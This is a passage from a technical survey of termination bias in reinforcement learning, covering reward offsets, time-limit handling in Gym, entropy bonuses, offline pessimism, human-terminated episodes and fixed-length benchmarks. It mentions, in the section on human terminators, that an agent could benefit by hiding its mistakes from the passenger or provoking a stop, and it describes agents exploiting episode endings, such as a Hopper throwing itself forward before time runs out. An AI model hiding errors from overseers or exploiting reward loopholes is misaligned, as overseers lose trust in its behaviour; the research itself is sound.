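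Without discounting, whether the agent ends the episode depends on the total reward around each loop, meaning any path that returns to its starting state. If some loop has positive total reward, the agent can collect reward forever and never ends the episode. If every loop has negative total reward, the agent always ends the episode.

Some tasks tolerate a larger offset than others. In the maze with −1 per step, taking one step away from the exit and one step back has a total advantage of −2, so an offset below +1 per step leaves the total negative. In a task where the best policy goes on forever, the best loop has a total advantage of zero, so even a tiny negative offset makes the agent try to end the episode. Discounting weakens both effects.

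The paper tests this in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds with simulated judges. One agent used the learned advantage as a reward, and the other took the action with the highest advantage in each state. Their scores differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which agent would do better. In the other two runs, both agents did nearly as well as possible.

Adding absorbing-state steps to the comparisons brought the highest learned value in each state closer to zero, but not to zero. The paper therefore warns that an "arbitrary bias to seek or avoid termination" is frequent even with these steps added. A bias in the direction the task calls for need not affect the score, so the bias could be frequent even though only 7% of the runs showed any difference in score.

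Choosing the action with the highest advantage avoids the problem, because adding the same constant to every action's advantage doesn't change their order. But this requires accurate advantages for single steps, which comparisons of long segments may not provide. *PAWS* (2026) learns an advantage function from 500 comparisons of 64-step segments and updates the policy on whole segments. Its success rate fell steadily as the segments used for updates became shorter.

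## Learning rules that lengthen or shorten episodes, 2018 to 2026

A correct reward does not rule out termination bias, because agents rarely learn from complete returns. Most algorithms keep an estimate V of the return still to come from each state. After every step they move it towards a *target*, made up of the reward just received and the estimate for the next state:

target = r + γV(s′).

Researchers call this *bootstrapping*. It lets the learner update before the episode ends, but a programmer has to decide what replaces V(s′) when the data stop. Many algorithms also add terms to r, for example to encourage exploration or caution. Either choice can change the value of ending an episode relative to continuing it. So can dividing each update by the length of the answer, as some language-model training does.

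### Time limits mistaken for endings

For tasks that could have continued past the time limit, Pardo and colleagues compare two rules:

- Wrong: the target is r whenever the episode stops, and r + γV(s′) otherwise.
- Corrected: the target is r at terminal states, and r + γV(s′) everywhere else, including at the time limit.

Suppose an agent earns +1 on every step with γ = 0.99 and cannot tell one step from another. Continuing indefinitely is worth 100. If the learning rule treats a 300-step time limit as a true ending, one step in 300 gets the wrong target of 1, and the value estimate settles at about 75, the solution of V = 1 + 0.99 × (299/300) × V. If the agent could also leave for a single reward of 90, it would do so, although staying is worth more. With a limit of 50 steps, the estimate falls to about 34.

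Negative rewards reverse the direction of the bias. At −1 per step, wandering forever has a value of −100, but the wrong rule estimates it at about −75. The agent would then keep wandering rather than take an exit with a penalty of 90, even though the exit is better.

In a grid world with a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 200 steps, the wrong rule gives a step cut off by the limit a target of −1, the same as a step onto the goal. A distant square can therefore look as if it were next to the goal. Reusing stored experience, a common way to stabilise training, made this worse because the places where cutoffs happen change as the agent improves, but the store still contains the old ones. Pardo and colleagues found that learning deteriorated quickly as the store grew. With the corrected rule, the store's size made almost no difference.

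In another grid world, reaching one corner gave a reward of 50, reaching the opposite corner gave 20, and each move gave -1. Training episodes lasted at most three steps. An agent trained with the wrong rule always headed for the nearer corner. With the corrected rule, it learned to head for the better corner, even from squares too far away to reach it within a training episode.

The correction also worked on Hopper. The agent trained on episodes of at most 300 steps (the paper's introduction says 200) and learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours. Another task was to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, about enough to reach one target. In 1,000-step tests, the agent trained with the corrected rule reached far more targets than the agent trained with the usual rule.

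The corrected rule relies on the estimate V(s′) at the cutoff. If the agent has seldom been near that state, or has never continued from it, that estimate is largely a guess, and the rule adds it to the target. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting training episodes from varied states, so that some episodes pass through the states where others were cut off.

When the time limit is part of the task, the agent instead needs to observe how much time remains. In one of their examples, a jump earns a reward of 1 but lands the agent in a trap that gives a reward of -1 on every later step. The best plan is to wait and jump on the last step, which an agent cannot learn without observing the time remaining. A Hopper agent given this information learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, gaining distance because the resulting fall no longer affected its reward. The same behaviour would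 be a failure in a robot meant to keep walking.

### Two flags instead of one

For years, Gym, the most common software for reinforcement learning tasks, encouraged the wrong rule. It returned a single flag called "done" when an episode stopped for any reason, and recorded time limits in a separate field that many programmers didn't know about. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that on 21 July 2022, only one of the top four Google results for tutorials on DQN, a popular algorithm, handled time limits correctly.

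Version 0.26 of Gym, and its successor Gymnasium, replaced the flag with two, "terminated" and "truncated". The foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* shows the old and new targets side by side:

old: reward + (1 − done) · γ · next value

new: reward + (1 − terminated) · γ · next value

The developers rejected designs that would have let old programs keep running, because those programs would have kept ignoring the difference without producing an error, and nothing would have prompted anyone to fix them.

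The flags still depend on someone's judgement about the task. *Gymnasium* (2024), the paper describing the software, uses the example of a car that races a set number of laps. The agent should drive for exactly that many laps if the last one counts as termination, but as though the race continued if it counts as truncation. Leaving the permitted area is harder to classify. The foundation's *Handling Time Limits* lists a robot falling over as termination and going out of bounds as truncation. But an agent that never continues from beyond the boundary has no data on what follows, so its estimate there can stay wrong indefinitely.

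The two-flag design has spread. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes Gymnasium's interface as the standard for many environments, and *Jaxnasium* (2026), a newer library, also returns both flags. Fast training programs often restart an episode automatically, so the "next state" they return is the first state of a new episode. Bootstrapping from that state would credit the agent with the value of a fresh start, so Jaxnasium stores the last observation of the old episode separately.

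### Paying for randomness

An agent that settles on one course of action too early may never find a better one. Many algorithms therefore reward randomness, measured by the *entropy* of the policy:

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the available actions and p is the probability of each. An agent that always picks the same action has zero entropy. *Soft actor-critic* (SAC), a widely used algorithm from 2018, adds αH to the reward at each step, with a weight α that sets how much randomness is worth.

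No bonus follows the end of the episode, so αH acts as a step offset. With four equally likely actions, H = log 4 = 1.386, and a weight of 0.1 gives 0.139 per step. With γ = 0.99, the total over 100 steps is

0.139 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.99) = 8.8.

Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. An agent that reaches it on the tenth step collects about 0.9 for the goal and 1.3 in bonuses, for a total of 2.2. It would collect four times as much by choosing actions at random for 100 steps, if it didn't reach the goal by accident. Finishing promptly is worthwhile only if the reward for the goal is more than 0.139 × 0.99/0.01, or about 13.7.

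With a finite list of actions, entropy is never negative, so the bias is always towards longer episodes. When actions are continuous quantities, such as the force on a joint, the formula uses probability densities, and entropy can be positive or negative. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has entropy log w. A driver that steers uniformly at random within 10 degrees of straight ahead therefore has an entropy of 3.0 if the program measures angles in degrees and −1.05 if it measures them in radians. The same behaviour would receive a bonus on every step in the first program and a penalty in the second.

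SAC commonly uses actions between −1 and 1. For a single action dimension, the policy's entropy is then log 2 ≈ 0.69 when actions are fully random, and it becomes negative once the policy spreads evenly over less than half of the range. The entropy bonus can therefore switch during training from prolonging episodes to ending them, although its weight α has usually shrunk by then.

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, call the effect *reward inflation*. They demonstrate it on a chain of five positions, where each step gives a reward of −0.05 and the episode ends when the agent reaches the right-hand end. Only a tenth of the action range moves the agent to the right. With the entropy weight α fixed at 0.2, a random agent receives an entropy bonus of 0.14 per step, for a net reward of 0.09. SAC made hardly any progress in this setting. When it could lower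 α, it eventually succeeded every time, but it learned more slowly than versions without the inflation.

They then let the episode continue after the agent reached the right-hand end and changed nothing else, including the reward and the algorithm. The bonus now applied everywhere, and SAC did as well as the repaired versions. This is good evidence that ending the episode there caused the trouble.

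A less artificial example is a two-legged walking robot that could earn 300 for reaching a distant point and lost 100 if it fell. After two million steps of training, one SAC agent was doing the splits on the ground and going nowhere. The behaviour had begun soon after one million steps, when most episodes were reaching the time limit and the entropy bonus was still positive. The bonus had mostly faded by about 1.2 million steps, but the agent was slow to change its behaviour, so a bias that disappears by the end of training can still affect the finished policy.

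Yu and colleagues propose two remedies. SACZero subtracts a running average from the entropy bonus, so that an average step receives no bonus. SACLite removes the bonus from the value estimates but keeps it in the policy update, where it encourages randomness so that the agent still explores.

SACLite did well on most of Yu and colleagues' tasks, but termination bias explains only part of its advantage. SAC was also much worse than SACLite on two robot-arm tasks whose episodes never end early, where a constant bonus would be harmless. Yu and colleagues suggest that the changing size of the bonus makes the value estimates unstable, or that the bonus diverts the agent from the task. SACZero, which has no average offset, also did worse than SACLite on a harder version of the walking task. All three versions performed about equally on Hopper and two other robots whose episodes end when they get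 into a bad position. The bias was evidently too small relative to the task reward to affect the result there.

### Sensible behaviour from wrong rewards

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains an agent on a fixed set of recorded episodes. The agent cannot try out new actions, so an action missing from the data may look far better than it is. Most offline algorithms guard against this with *pessimism*, which lowers the estimated value of anything the data cover poorly. One method subtracts a penalty at each step proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action was taken in that state in the data.

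Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of wrong rewards by replacing every recorded reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward multiplied by −1. Negating the reward turns Hopper's survival bonus into a penalty, so an agent that only maximised the negated reward would fall over as soon as possible.

The table gives average episode lengths for ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm, on three sets of Hopper recordings. The maximum is 1,000 steps.

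| Source of the recordings | Recorded episodes | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 22 | 79 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
| Moderately good policy | 457 | 808 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Mixture of policies | 197 | 1,000 | 905 | 909 | 910 |

The agents stayed up far longer than the robots in the recordings, even when the reward penalised them for it. Pessimism accounts for the first part of the explanation. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves almost as if its reward were

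r̃(s, a) − λ · [1 if the pair (s, a) never appears in the data, 0 otherwise],

where r̃ is the recorded reward, right or wrong, and λ is a large number. The agent therefore avoids states from which it would have to leave the data, even many steps later. ATAC's settings allow this penalty to outweigh any reward. If the worst recorded reward is −1 and γ = 0.99, staying within the data can cost at most 100, while the lowest value that the algorithm allows is −200.

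The second part is the lengths of the recorded episodes. A Hopper recording stops when the robot falls, so an agent following a clumsy run soon has no data to follow. It can stay within the data only by following the long runs, which come from robots that were hopping well. In the recordings from the moderately good policy, the score was almost proportional to length, so staying within the data amounts to imitating the best runs.

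HalfCheetah provides a natural comparison because the robot's episodes always last 1,000 steps, however badly it performs. Agents trained there on wrong rewards mostly did no better than behavioural cloning. Those trained on recordings from an expert did better, because keeping to the recorded behaviour meant copying the expert.

Li and colleagues strengthened the Hopper result by deleting the final fall from each recording before training on wrong rewards. A fall is a terminal state, which counts as staying in one place forever, so an agent could have remained within the data by falling. For the random policy's recordings, deleting the falls lengthened episodes from 79 steps to 567 even with the true reward, so much of the contrast in the table's first row may come from the deletion. For the moderately good policy's recordings, the deletion made little difference, 840 steps against 808.

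They also tried up to four settings of each algorithm for each dataset and wrong reward, and kept the one that scored best on the true reward. The true reward therefore influenced the choice of agents that were meant to be trained without it. This can't explain how an agent learned to stay up for 1,000 steps, but it probably makes the method look more dependable than it would be for someone without the true reward.

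The effect also depends on the algorithm. On the mixed recordings, CQL, another common offline method, kept Hopper up for 802 steps with the true reward but only 25 with zero reward. A robot can also stay up without hopping well. Agents trained on the mixed recordings with wrong rewards generally scored lower than those trained with the true reward, because varied data contain many ways to survive.

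The survival instinct can also make an agent finish sooner. Li and colleagues trained simulated robot arms on tasks such as opening a door, using recordings that ended in a terminal state on success and timed out after 500 steps otherwise. Success therefore counted as a state where the agent could stay forever, while a failed attempt eventually ran out of data. ATAC and a similar algorithm generally matched or beat behavioural cloning when trained with wrong rewards, even though the random and negated rewards made the long failures worth more than the successes. Marking success as terminal gives the learner information about the task that the rewards do not contain. Without that marking, all the recordings would have been 500 steps long and the advantage would generally have disappeared.

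Correcting the rewards does not remove the bias, because it comes from which episodes the data contain and how they end. If the longest recordings show bad behaviour, a pessimistic agent may learn that behaviour even from a correct reward. Adding recordings that cover more of the task gives the reward more influence, but also makes errors in it more harmful. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as well as the true one, to show how much of a score depends on the reward.

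### When a person stops the episode

A passenger in a self-driving car may end the trip after several uncomfortable manoeuvres. Like a time limit, this stop comes from outside the agent, but the agent's behaviour caused it. Bootstrapping past the stop, as the corrected rule does at a time limit, would credit the agent with rewards that it has forfeited.

Suppose a reckless driver receives a reward of 3 per step and has a 5% chance of being stopped at each step, while a careful driver receives 1 and has a 1% chance. A learner that ignores the stops and uses γ = 0.99 for both values reckless driving at 300 and careful driving at 100. When the stops are included, the expected total reward is 3/0.05 = 60 for reckless driving and 1/0.01 = 100 for careful driving. Ignoring the stops therefore favours behaviour that shortens the episode.

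Real passengers do not react to the present moment alone. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, assume that the observer keeps a running total C of costs that the agent can't see. At each step the probability of a stop is

P(C) = 1/(1 + exp(−(C − b))),

where b sets the observer's patience. With b = 5 and a cost of 1 per mistake, the probability is 0.7% per step before any mistakes, 12% after three and 50% after five. The stop may come long after the mistakes that provoked it, so an agent that sees only the current state cannot tell what went wrong.

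Their algorithm, TermPG, first estimates the costs from past episodes. Steps on which nobody intervened are also informative, since they suggest that the total was still low. It then adds the estimated total to the agent's description of the state and replaces the fixed discount factor with the probability of not being stopped:

Q(s, a, C) = r(s, a) + [1 − P(C)] · Q(s′, a′, C′).

The last term is an average over possible next states and actions, and C′ is the new total. Three neural networks estimate the costs, and the algorithm uses the lowest estimate so that it does not avoid unfamiliar behaviour too soon.

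In a driving game, the agent earned points for overtaking, and a simulated passenger disliked it when the car picked up coins. TermPG scored 8.7, compared with 5.3 for an ordinary algorithm and 5.9 for one with a fixed penalty for being stopped. An agent that remembered earlier steps but had no model of what the passenger disliked scored only 3.4, so memory alone was evidently not enough to work out which earlier events had annoyed the passenger.

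The test with human judgements is less conclusive. Five people marked the points where they would have stopped the car, giving 512 examples, and a model trained on these was used to simulate the passenger. TermPG scored 8.3 and the fixed penalty scored 7.4, but this difference is smaller than the spread among the five training runs of either method.

A fixed penalty for stopping is simpler than modelling the risk, but the task does not determine how large it should be. Modelling the risk sets the penalty for each stop equal to the reward that the agent loses by it. Adding a fixed penalty to TermPG raised its score from 9.7 to 11.8 in a small version of Space Invaders but lowered it from 8.2 to 5.1 in Breakout. When Tennenholtz and colleagues removed the variable discount, the Breakout score fell to 0.5.

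They argue that avoiding a stop and earning reward are the same goal, because an agent that lasts longer collects more. This holds because their rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a stopped agent receives zero. If every reward were lower by 1, the agent could only lose points by continuing, and it could use an accurate model of the passenger to provoke a stop. Even with positive rewards, the agent gains from anything that makes a stop less likely. In the game, the only way to do that is to drive more considerately, but an agent that could hide its mistakes from the passenger would also benefit.

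Later work has extended the model. *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts* (2023) treats that model as a special case of tasks in which past behaviour changes a hidden condition, such as a user's patience with a recommender system. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) drops the assumption that a stop is final. A person can take over for a set number of steps, with a fixed penalty, and the aim is to explain the agent's strengths and weaknesses well enough for that person to judge when to step in. The value of a stop depends on how well the person performs during those steps and on the size of the penalty.

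## Why variable-length benchmarks mislead, and the move to fixed-length evaluation, 2017 to 2026

An agent can score well on a variable-horizon task without learning anything from people. Its algorithm may be biased toward prolonging or ending episodes, whichever the task rewards, or the agent may have got most of the information it needed from the rule that ends episodes. Average scores on a *benchmark*, a standard set of tasks for comparing algorithms, can hide both effects.

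### A ranking that depends on the choice of tasks

Suppose a researcher compares three algorithms on a scale where 0 is a random agent and 100 is the expert. Two of them ignore the human data and give the same reward on every step, +1 for one and −1 for the other. The third learns from the human data and has no termination bias, but scores only 50. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Algorithm | Survival task | Completion task | Average of 4 survival tasks and 1 completion task | Average of 1 survival task and 4 completion tasks | Any task at fixed length |
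|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always +1 | 90 | 0 | 72 | 18 | 0 |
| Always −1 | 0 | 90 | 18 | 72 | 0 |
| Unbiased learner | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The unbiased learner, the only algorithm that learned from people, comes second in both mixed benchmarks. "Always +1" has the highest average when survival tasks make up more than about 56% of the benchmark, and "always −1" does when they make up less than 44%. Between those shares, the unbiased learner leads by at most 5 points, which a researcher with only a few training runs could easily attribute to chance.

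In the last column, the constant rewards no longer favour any behaviour, so only the human data can raise a score.

Real algorithms usually combine some bias with some learning, which makes the problem harder to see. A bias in the wrong direction can also make a good learner look poor. The maintainers of the imitation library warn of illusory differences between algorithms, and even between two implementations of the same algorithm. This could easily happen with GAIL, since one programmer may use the reward −log(1 − D) and another log D.

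Benchmarks are often skewed toward one kind of task. In the study by Orsini and colleagues, all five variable-length tasks were survival tasks. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) write in their paper on the *imitation* library that variable horizons have confounded earlier evaluations, meaning that researchers could mistake the effect of episode length for the effect of learning.

### What the ending rule reveals

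A balanced set of tasks or an unbiased algorithm would make the ranking fairer. The library's maintainers raise a stronger objection, that the information leak would remain even then.

In pole-balancing, the rule that stops the episode when the pole falls already defines failure. A learner doesn't have to work out from human data which angles are bad or how the cart should move. It only has to find out whether longer episodes are better or worse, and ordinary reinforcement learning can discover the rest by trial and error. The same is true of the task where a car must drive up a hill, except that shorter episodes are better. In each task, the learner therefore needs only one bit of human data, which a single comparison between a long episode and a short one could supply.

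Learning a reward for the absorbing state doesn't stop episode endings from leaking information about the task. It lets the algorithm learn the right sign for the reward from the data, whereas an unrepaired algorithm has a fixed sign that suits some tasks and not others. According to the imitation library's maintainers, the repair only lets all algorithms exploit the leak equally. This makes comparisons between algorithms fairer, but a good score still predicts little about performance on tasks without such an informative ending.

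The leak also makes large differences in learning look small. Suppose an agent can get 90 of the 100 points in a task just by avoiding the end of the episode, and needs the demonstrations for the other 10. An algorithm that learns 20% of what the demonstrations can teach scores 92, and one that learns 80% scores 98, so learning four times as much adds only 6 points.

One bit of information is not always enough. In the lava room that Jena and colleagues used, the learner can tell from the ending rule that two kinds of place matter, but not which kind to prefer.

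Software can reveal more than when an episode stops. As Dsouza points out in *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, Gym's extra information field can show whether an episode ended at a time limit, and some robot tasks use the field to report success. Common training code reads the time-limit entry to estimate the rewards beyond the cutoff. A learner needs to know which endings were genuine to handle time limits correctly, but this also gives it information about the task.

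### Two early warnings

Christiano and colleagues recognised in 2017 that the end of an episode can leak information about the reward. Episodes in their robot tasks would normally stop when certain measurements left a set range, for instance because the robot had fallen. They let the episodes continue and added a penalty to the true reward for leaving the range. The agent never saw the true reward, so it could learn about the penalty only from people's comparisons.

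The Atari experiments in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) hid the loss of a life and the end of a game from the agent. The game still restarted, but the agent experienced its play as one continuous episode. The experiments also covered the score with a black rectangle and hid the count of enemy ships in one game and the speedometer in another, because the agent could have read the reward off the screen. After these changes, according to the paper, "human feedback provides its only guidance about what it ought to do."

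The agent had to learn that dying was bad from comparisons between clips, as it learned everything else. The instructions for the human judges described a clip in which the agent dies as "definitely bad" and told them to count a clip that starts after the death as average play. When a program replaced the judges, it applied a penalty at the end of each game, except in Pong.

A year later, the same issue came up in research without human data. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 54 tasks, including 48 Atari games, with no reward except *curiosity*, which is the agent's error in predicting what it will observe next. They wanted to know how far curiosity alone would take an agent, and they noticed that the "done" signal at the end of an episode could spoil the experiment. They write that with this signal, a reward of +1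 for each step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score in some games, such as Breakout, while negative rewards make the agent end the game as fast as it can. They mention this in passing and give no figures.

Their curiosity reward was a squared error, which is never negative, so if episodes had ended at death as usual, it would have rewarded survival regardless of which observations produced large errors. They removed the end-of-episode signal and let the value estimates continue across deaths, which made death an ordinary transition back to the start of the game.

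The agents still tended to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game. They had seen the start many times and could predict it well, so returning there earned them little. Curious agents outscored random ones in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the program encoded the images. Agents can evidently learn a fair amount of competent play without the "done" signal. But removing the signal removes only the automatic zero after death. The game still sends the player back to the start, and an agent can have other reasons to seek or avoid that.

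### Making every episode the same length

The software collection seals (Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications, 2020) contains "renovated" versions of common benchmark tasks. Its developers removed episode boundaries, visible scores and other side channels, and made sure that the agent's observations include everything needed to compute the true reward.

For walking robots, the conversion can be as simple as switching off the ending rule. The seals versions of Hopper, Ant and Walker run until the time limit, even if the robot falls or gets into another bad position. HalfCheetah and Swimmer needed no such change because their episodes never end early.

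Other tasks have no natural continuation. For these, the code of seals includes a wrapper that pads the episode:

1. When the task ends, the wrapper passes on the last observation and reward but reports that the episode is continuing.
2. From the next step on, it ignores the agent's actions and keeps returning the same observation, with a reward of zero unless the user chooses another value.
3. It never signals an end, so the user has to add a time limit.

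Suppose one car reaches the top of the hill after 110 steps and another after 180, and the wrapper extends both episodes to 200 steps. If the learned reward has an offset of c per step, it used to add 110c to one return and 180c to the other. Now it adds 200c to both. Without discounting, and with a learned reward of r_top at the top and r_drive on the way there, the two returns are

fast car: 110 r_drive + 90 r_top

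slow car: 180 r_drive + 20 r_top.

The fast car's return is higher by 70(r_top − r_drive). The learner must therefore learn that being at the top is better than driving, which it cannot infer from the sign of the reward. The calculation assumes that the learned reward also applies to the padded steps. If a programmer leaves the reward on those steps at zero while the agent trains on the learned reward, the original bias returns.

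This padding has an advantage over the single absorbing state in DAC. By default the wrapper repeats the last observation, so an episode that ended in lava looks different from one that ended at the goal. The objection of Jena and colleagues therefore does not apply unless the user chooses one fixed observation for every ending.

For games, seals offers a wrapper that starts a new game immediately and hides the boundary, much as Christiano and colleagues did. One option adds an extra step at each restart, with a default reward of zero. An agent that receives +1 on all other steps would miss that reward at each restart, so this option brings back a small bias toward prolonging games.

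The imitation library enforces its maintainers' recommendation. It raises an error if a user tries to train GAIL, AIRL or a reward learner based on comparisons in a variable-horizon task, unless the user sets the option "allow_variable_horizon". Behavioural cloning and DAgger, a related method in which the expert supplies the correct actions for situations the learner gets into, are exempt. Both learn from individual steps, so episode lengths can't help them. A variable-length benchmark can therefore favour GAIL over behavioural cloning, its usual point of comparison, for reasons unrelated to how well either learns from the expert.

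The maintainers accept the override for studying the bias itself or for checking that code still runs. They also think it can be reasonable when the ending rule is trivial compared with the behaviour. Their example is a robot solving a Rubik's cube in a task that ends if it falls over. Knowing that it shouldn't fall barely helps the robot solve the cube, but they still expect researchers to disclose the leak prominently. They will not tune the library's algorithms for variable-horizon tasks, because they don't regard improvements there as real progress.

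Gleave and colleagues report the scores of the library's algorithms on robots with fixed-length episodes. The scores below are averages over five training runs for the three robots whose episodes could originally end early.

| Policy | Hopper | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −60 | −22 | −356 |
| Expert | 2,631 | 2,673 | 2,408 |
| GAIL | 2,671 | 2,643 | 2,126 |
| AIRL | 2,675 | 722 | −110 |
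| Behavioural cloning | 2,243 | 2,512 | 1,953 |

In the earlier Hopper experiment, an agent rewarded by an untrained discriminator got a third of the way to the expert's score, so the leak made it hard to tell how much GAIL was learning from demonstrations. A constant reward would teach an agent nothing here, yet GAIL matched the expert on Hopper and came close on the other two robots. These results show that GAIL can learn these behaviours from demonstrations.

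The early ending bias of AIRL's reward formula could explain poor results on the ordinary versions of Walker and Ant, but not on these versions, where no episode can end early. Gleave and colleagues suggest that AIRL may not do well on Walker, where its inventors had not tested it, and they note that the inventors used a modified version of Ant.

### The case for letting episodes end

Fixed-length tasks cannot detect termination bias. An algorithm that learns a reward with a large offset gets the same score as one that learns the reward without it, but the offset may make an agent stall or quit if the reward is reused in a task where the agent can decide when to finish. The risk is greatest for methods such as AIRL, which are meant to produce rewards that people can reuse elsewhere. A fixed-length score is a good measure of what an algorithm learned from people, but it is not evidence that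 the reward is safe in a task where the episode length can vary.

Many real tasks do end. A delivery robot that has dropped off a parcel should fetch the next one, and training it to sit still for the remaining steps is at best unnecessary. Dsouza objects on practical grounds that the fixed-length tasks in seals leave the available actions unchanged, so it is unclear what the agent should do after reaching the goal. When the wrapper ignores the agent's actions, the choice has no effect on the task, but it can still affect a discriminator that takes actions as input. If the padded demonstrations always contain "stand still" and the agent moves at random after finishing, the discriminator can tell them apart by actions that do nothing.

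Ending rules are also an easy and legitimate way to give an agent knowledge. A designer who can write "stop if the robot falls" in one line has little reason to pay people for hundreds of comparisons that teach the same thing. The maintainers of the imitation library don't really dispute this. They are concerned about researchers who compare algorithms and credit the algorithm with knowledge that came from the designer. The Rubik's cube exception allows ending rules that reveal little.

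They also acknowledge that early endings tend to speed up training. Suppose a walking robot falls after 50 steps in a task with a limit of 1,000. If the episode continues, the robot spends the remaining 95% of the steps on the floor, where its actions make little difference. If the episode stops at the fall, the same 1,000 steps cover 20 attempts at walking. Stopping early can also prevent damage to a physical robot.

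Ending training episodes early saves time, but the endings leak information to the agent. Testing the finished agent at a fixed length does not remove their effect, because the agent still uses what it learned from them during training. To measure how much the endings contributed, a researcher needs a comparison agent trained with the same endings and no human data.

### A discovered reward and the games it was tested on

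The fixed-length rule can be hard to apply consistently. In the 2025 study in which a language model proposed new reward formulas, Chirra and colleagues followed Gleave and colleagues in using 1,000-step episodes for simulated robots. They did not fix episode length for MinAtar, a set of simplified arcade games, because doing so "significantly degraded performance", though they don't explain why.

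The agents may have wasted much of their training on steps after the game was lost, in which case fixed lengths should have hurt every reward formula. Alternatively, the algorithms may have been relying on the ending as a guide to what to do. Fixed lengths should then have hurt the formulas with positive rewards but helped those with mostly negative rewards, which would no longer encourage the agent to lose quickly. Scores for each formula with and without fixed lengths could separate the two explanations, but Chirra and colleagues give only the general remark.

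The formula that Chirra and colleagues discovered always gives a reward between 0 and 1. Because the reward is never negative, it can encourage an agent to prolong the episode, which helps in games where good players last longer, even though the reward is meant to measure resemblance to the expert. This bias may explain part of the formula's success on MinAtar, but that is an inference they did not test.

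The paper's own comparisons offer some support. Chirra and colleagues also tried a formula based on the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how much two distributions differ:

r = √(expert's frequency / agent's frequency) − 1.

This reward can be positive or negative, but its average over the agent's own steps is negative until the agent matches the expert. The reward is about −0.63 on a step that the agent takes 7.4 times as often as the expert, a ratio typical of a nearly random agent. Scores are scaled so that a random agent gets 0 and the expert gets 1. On the robot Walker2d, this reward scored 0.98 and the discovered formula scored 0.95. On the games Asterix and Breakout, this reward scored −0.02 and −0.01, while the discovered formula scored 0.66 and 1.01. Two other formulas that can take either sign also scored about zero on both games, although they mostly did much better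 than random on the robots.

The reward works well when episodes have a fixed length and fails completely when the agent can end them, as we would expect from termination bias. But the comparison isn't clean, because the games differ from the robots in much more than episode length.

The formulas that survived the search support the same conclusion. Chirra and colleagues list the five best from each of three searches, two in Space Invaders and one in Breakout. Thirteen of the fifteen can never be negative, and the other two never fall below about −0.04. The searches started from a set that included AIRL's formula and log D, both of which can become strongly negative.

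The reward's sign cannot fully explain the discovered formula's advantage, however, because GAIL's formula is never negative either. GAIL's offset at perfect imitation is also larger, 0.69 per step against 0.25, yet the discovered formula had the higher average over three games in the standard set-up, 0.85 to 0.73. Chirra and colleagues repeated the comparison with other ways of restraining the discriminator during training, and the discovered formula did better in three of the five set-ups, including the standard one. They also tested its sigmoid and tanh factors separately in Space Invaders. Both factors keep the reward between 0 and 1, but neither did as well as their product.

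Another method, which replaces the classifier with a different kind of critic, scored 0.52 on Asterix and 0.91 on Breakout. It is hard to say which side this result supports, because the critic's output could have been positive or negative. The critic learns by maximising the difference between its average output on the expert's steps and on the agent's, so adding a constant to its output has no effect on that difference.

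The doubt therefore applies mainly to the discovered formula's large lead over AIRL's formula and log D on the games, and much less to its smaller lead over GAIL. Training an agent on the same games with a constant reward of 0.25 per step would show how much of the score it can earn from the reward's sign alone, without demonstrations.

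## Diagnostic tasks and other tests for the bias, 2020 to 2026

A benchmark score mixes termination bias with everything else an algorithm does well or badly. Freire and colleagues built DERAIL, a suite of small tasks, to separate such effects. Each task checks for one ability or known fault, much as a unit test checks one function. Two tasks, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, check for termination bias.

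### Two tasks with one choice

EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− both have three states. The agent starts in state 0, where every action leads to state 1. From state 1 it can go back to state 0 or move to state 2, which ends the episode. An episode lasts at most 10 moves. In EarlyTerm+ every reward is +1, so the expert moves between states 0 and 1 until it reaches the limit. In EarlyTerm− every reward is −1, so the expert moves to state 2 as soon as it can. The layout is adapted from the two-state loop of Kostrikov and colleagues.

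Freire and colleagues scale the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1. Counting one reward per move, leaving at once takes two moves and has a return of −2 in EarlyTerm−. A random agent has an even chance of leaving each time it reaches state 1, so its episodes last 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 moves with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. The average is

2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 6 × 1/8 + 8 × 1/16 + 10 × 1/16 = 3.875 moves.

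| Behaviour | Average moves | Return in EarlyTerm− | Score | Return in EarlyTerm+ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 2 | −2 | 1 | 2 | −0.31 |
| Choose at random | 3.875 | −3.875 | 0 | 3.875 | 0 |
| Continue to the limit | 10 | −10 | −3.27 | 10 | 1 |

The worst possible behaviour therefore scores −3.27 in EarlyTerm− but only −0.31 in EarlyTerm+. A random agent tends to leave early, so it is close to the worst case in EarlyTerm+. Freire and colleagues cut off scores at −1 to keep EarlyTerm− in line with their other tasks, but then an agent that goes back 72% of the time, averaging about 5.75 moves, gets −1, the same as one that never leaves. Reporting the average number of moves would avoid both problems.

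### Three versions of GAIL

Freire and colleagues ran each algorithm with 15 random seeds for 500,000 steps and left most settings at their defaults. The imitation learners received as many expert steps as they had training steps, so a lack of demonstrations can't explain a failure.

The versions of GAIL in two software libraries, imitation and Stable Baselines, matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. A third version, from Fu's published code, did the reverse.

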